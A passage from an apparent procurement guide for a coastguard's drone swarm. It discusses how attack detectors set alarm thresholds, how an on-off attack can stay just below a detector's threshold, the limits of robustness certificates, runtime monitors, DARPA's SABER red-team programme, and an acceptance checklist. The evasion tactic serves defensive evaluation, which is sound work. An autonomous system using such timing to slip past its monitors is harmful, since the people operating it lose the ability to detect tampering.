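Requiring three detections in a row before raising an alarm adds little delay against the obvious attack, but five seconds against the subtle one. That delay could matter, because the half-metre shifts that Zhang, Zhang and Mao used to make a car brake lasted only three frames. Ten drones also produce ten times as many false alarms as one, so the team would get a false alarm about every 84 seconds.

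An attacker who knows the rule can interfere for two checks, pause for one and start again. The detector then flags three checks in a row only if it raises a false alarm during a pause. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes such on-off attacks against detectors that add up evidence over time, and notes that they work especially well where operators insist on very few false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the threshold at random so that the attacker can't stay just below it.

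The false-alarm column is also too optimistic, because real errors come in clusters. Suppose all the detector's errors come from glare that lasts two seconds and returns every 40 seconds. The detector still errs on 5% of checks, but the rule of three now gives a false alarm every 40 seconds instead of every 14 minutes. Requiring five in a row instead of three would not help.

Clusters also arise without glare. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) explains that an error in a robot's estimate of its own position carries over into the next estimate, so consecutive checks are related even without an attack. The paper's remedy was to simulate the system for a million steps without an attack and count the alarms at each threshold. In one experiment in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*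 (2024), the version of the detector that did not correct for this kind of relation raised alarms constantly.

A threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate in new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that one robot monitor, set for 5% false alarms, produced 26.5% in use, while another produced 2.3%. The coastguard should count false alarms per mission on its own recorded flights, including some in glare, rain and strong wind.

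### Reading a certificate

A certificate covers both fixed and adaptive attacks if they stay within its limits. Those limits can be far narrower than the word "certified" suggests, so the coastguard should compare each one with the threat model.

The certified limit and the attacker's budget must be measured the same way, because a limit on the total change across all inputs allows far less change than the same number applied to each input. The proof should also cover the whole team, a whole mission and the policy the drones will use. Even then, as with the certificates for messages and smoothed policies, it may guarantee only that an attack cannot change an action, not that the action is good.

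Some assumptions can be monitored in flight. One example is a barrier certificate, a function that proves a system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones. If a neural network learned the function, the proof's conditions may not hold everywhere. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks for evidence of this while the system runs. It limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole run, however many checks it makes. In simulations of two benchmark systems with valid certificates, false alarms stayed within the limit. The coastguard would also need to know how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate.

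### Official testing

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) that aims to build a red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said that nobody had a well-developed way to assess such systems in the field.

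Two rules in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) would suit the coastguard. The red team will receive different amounts of information about the system, to measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters. It must also consider several sensors together, such as the cameras and laser scanner on a ground vehicle. For a swarm, the coastguard would have to add hostile members and false messages to these tests.

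An official test report deserves the same scrutiny as the contractor's brochure. For example, a drone may pass a demanding test of its radio encryption even if nobody tried to deceive its policy network.

### Acceptance checklist

The coastguard can accept a narrower claim if only some of these conditions hold, but it should then write down which attacks remain untested.

1. The claim names the point of entry, the number of hostile members, and the attacker's budget and knowledge, and all of them match the threat model.
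2. The test attacks succeed against the undefended team.
3. An independent team has trained a new attacker against the finished defence, and the attacker had the last move.
4. The team meets separate limits for missed boats, search time, collisions and recovery time, both with and without an attack.
5. At least 59 varied searches succeeded without a failure, or 92 of 93.
6. The tests included an unfamiliar attack, a combined attack and the full number of drones.
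7. The contractor counted false alarms per mission on recorded flights, in bad weather as well as good.
8. Any certificate covers the policy that the drones will actually fly, with limits at least as wide as the attacker's budget.
9. Trials with real drones agree with the simulator.
10. The contractor will repeat the tests after any change to the policy, the sensors or the size of the team.
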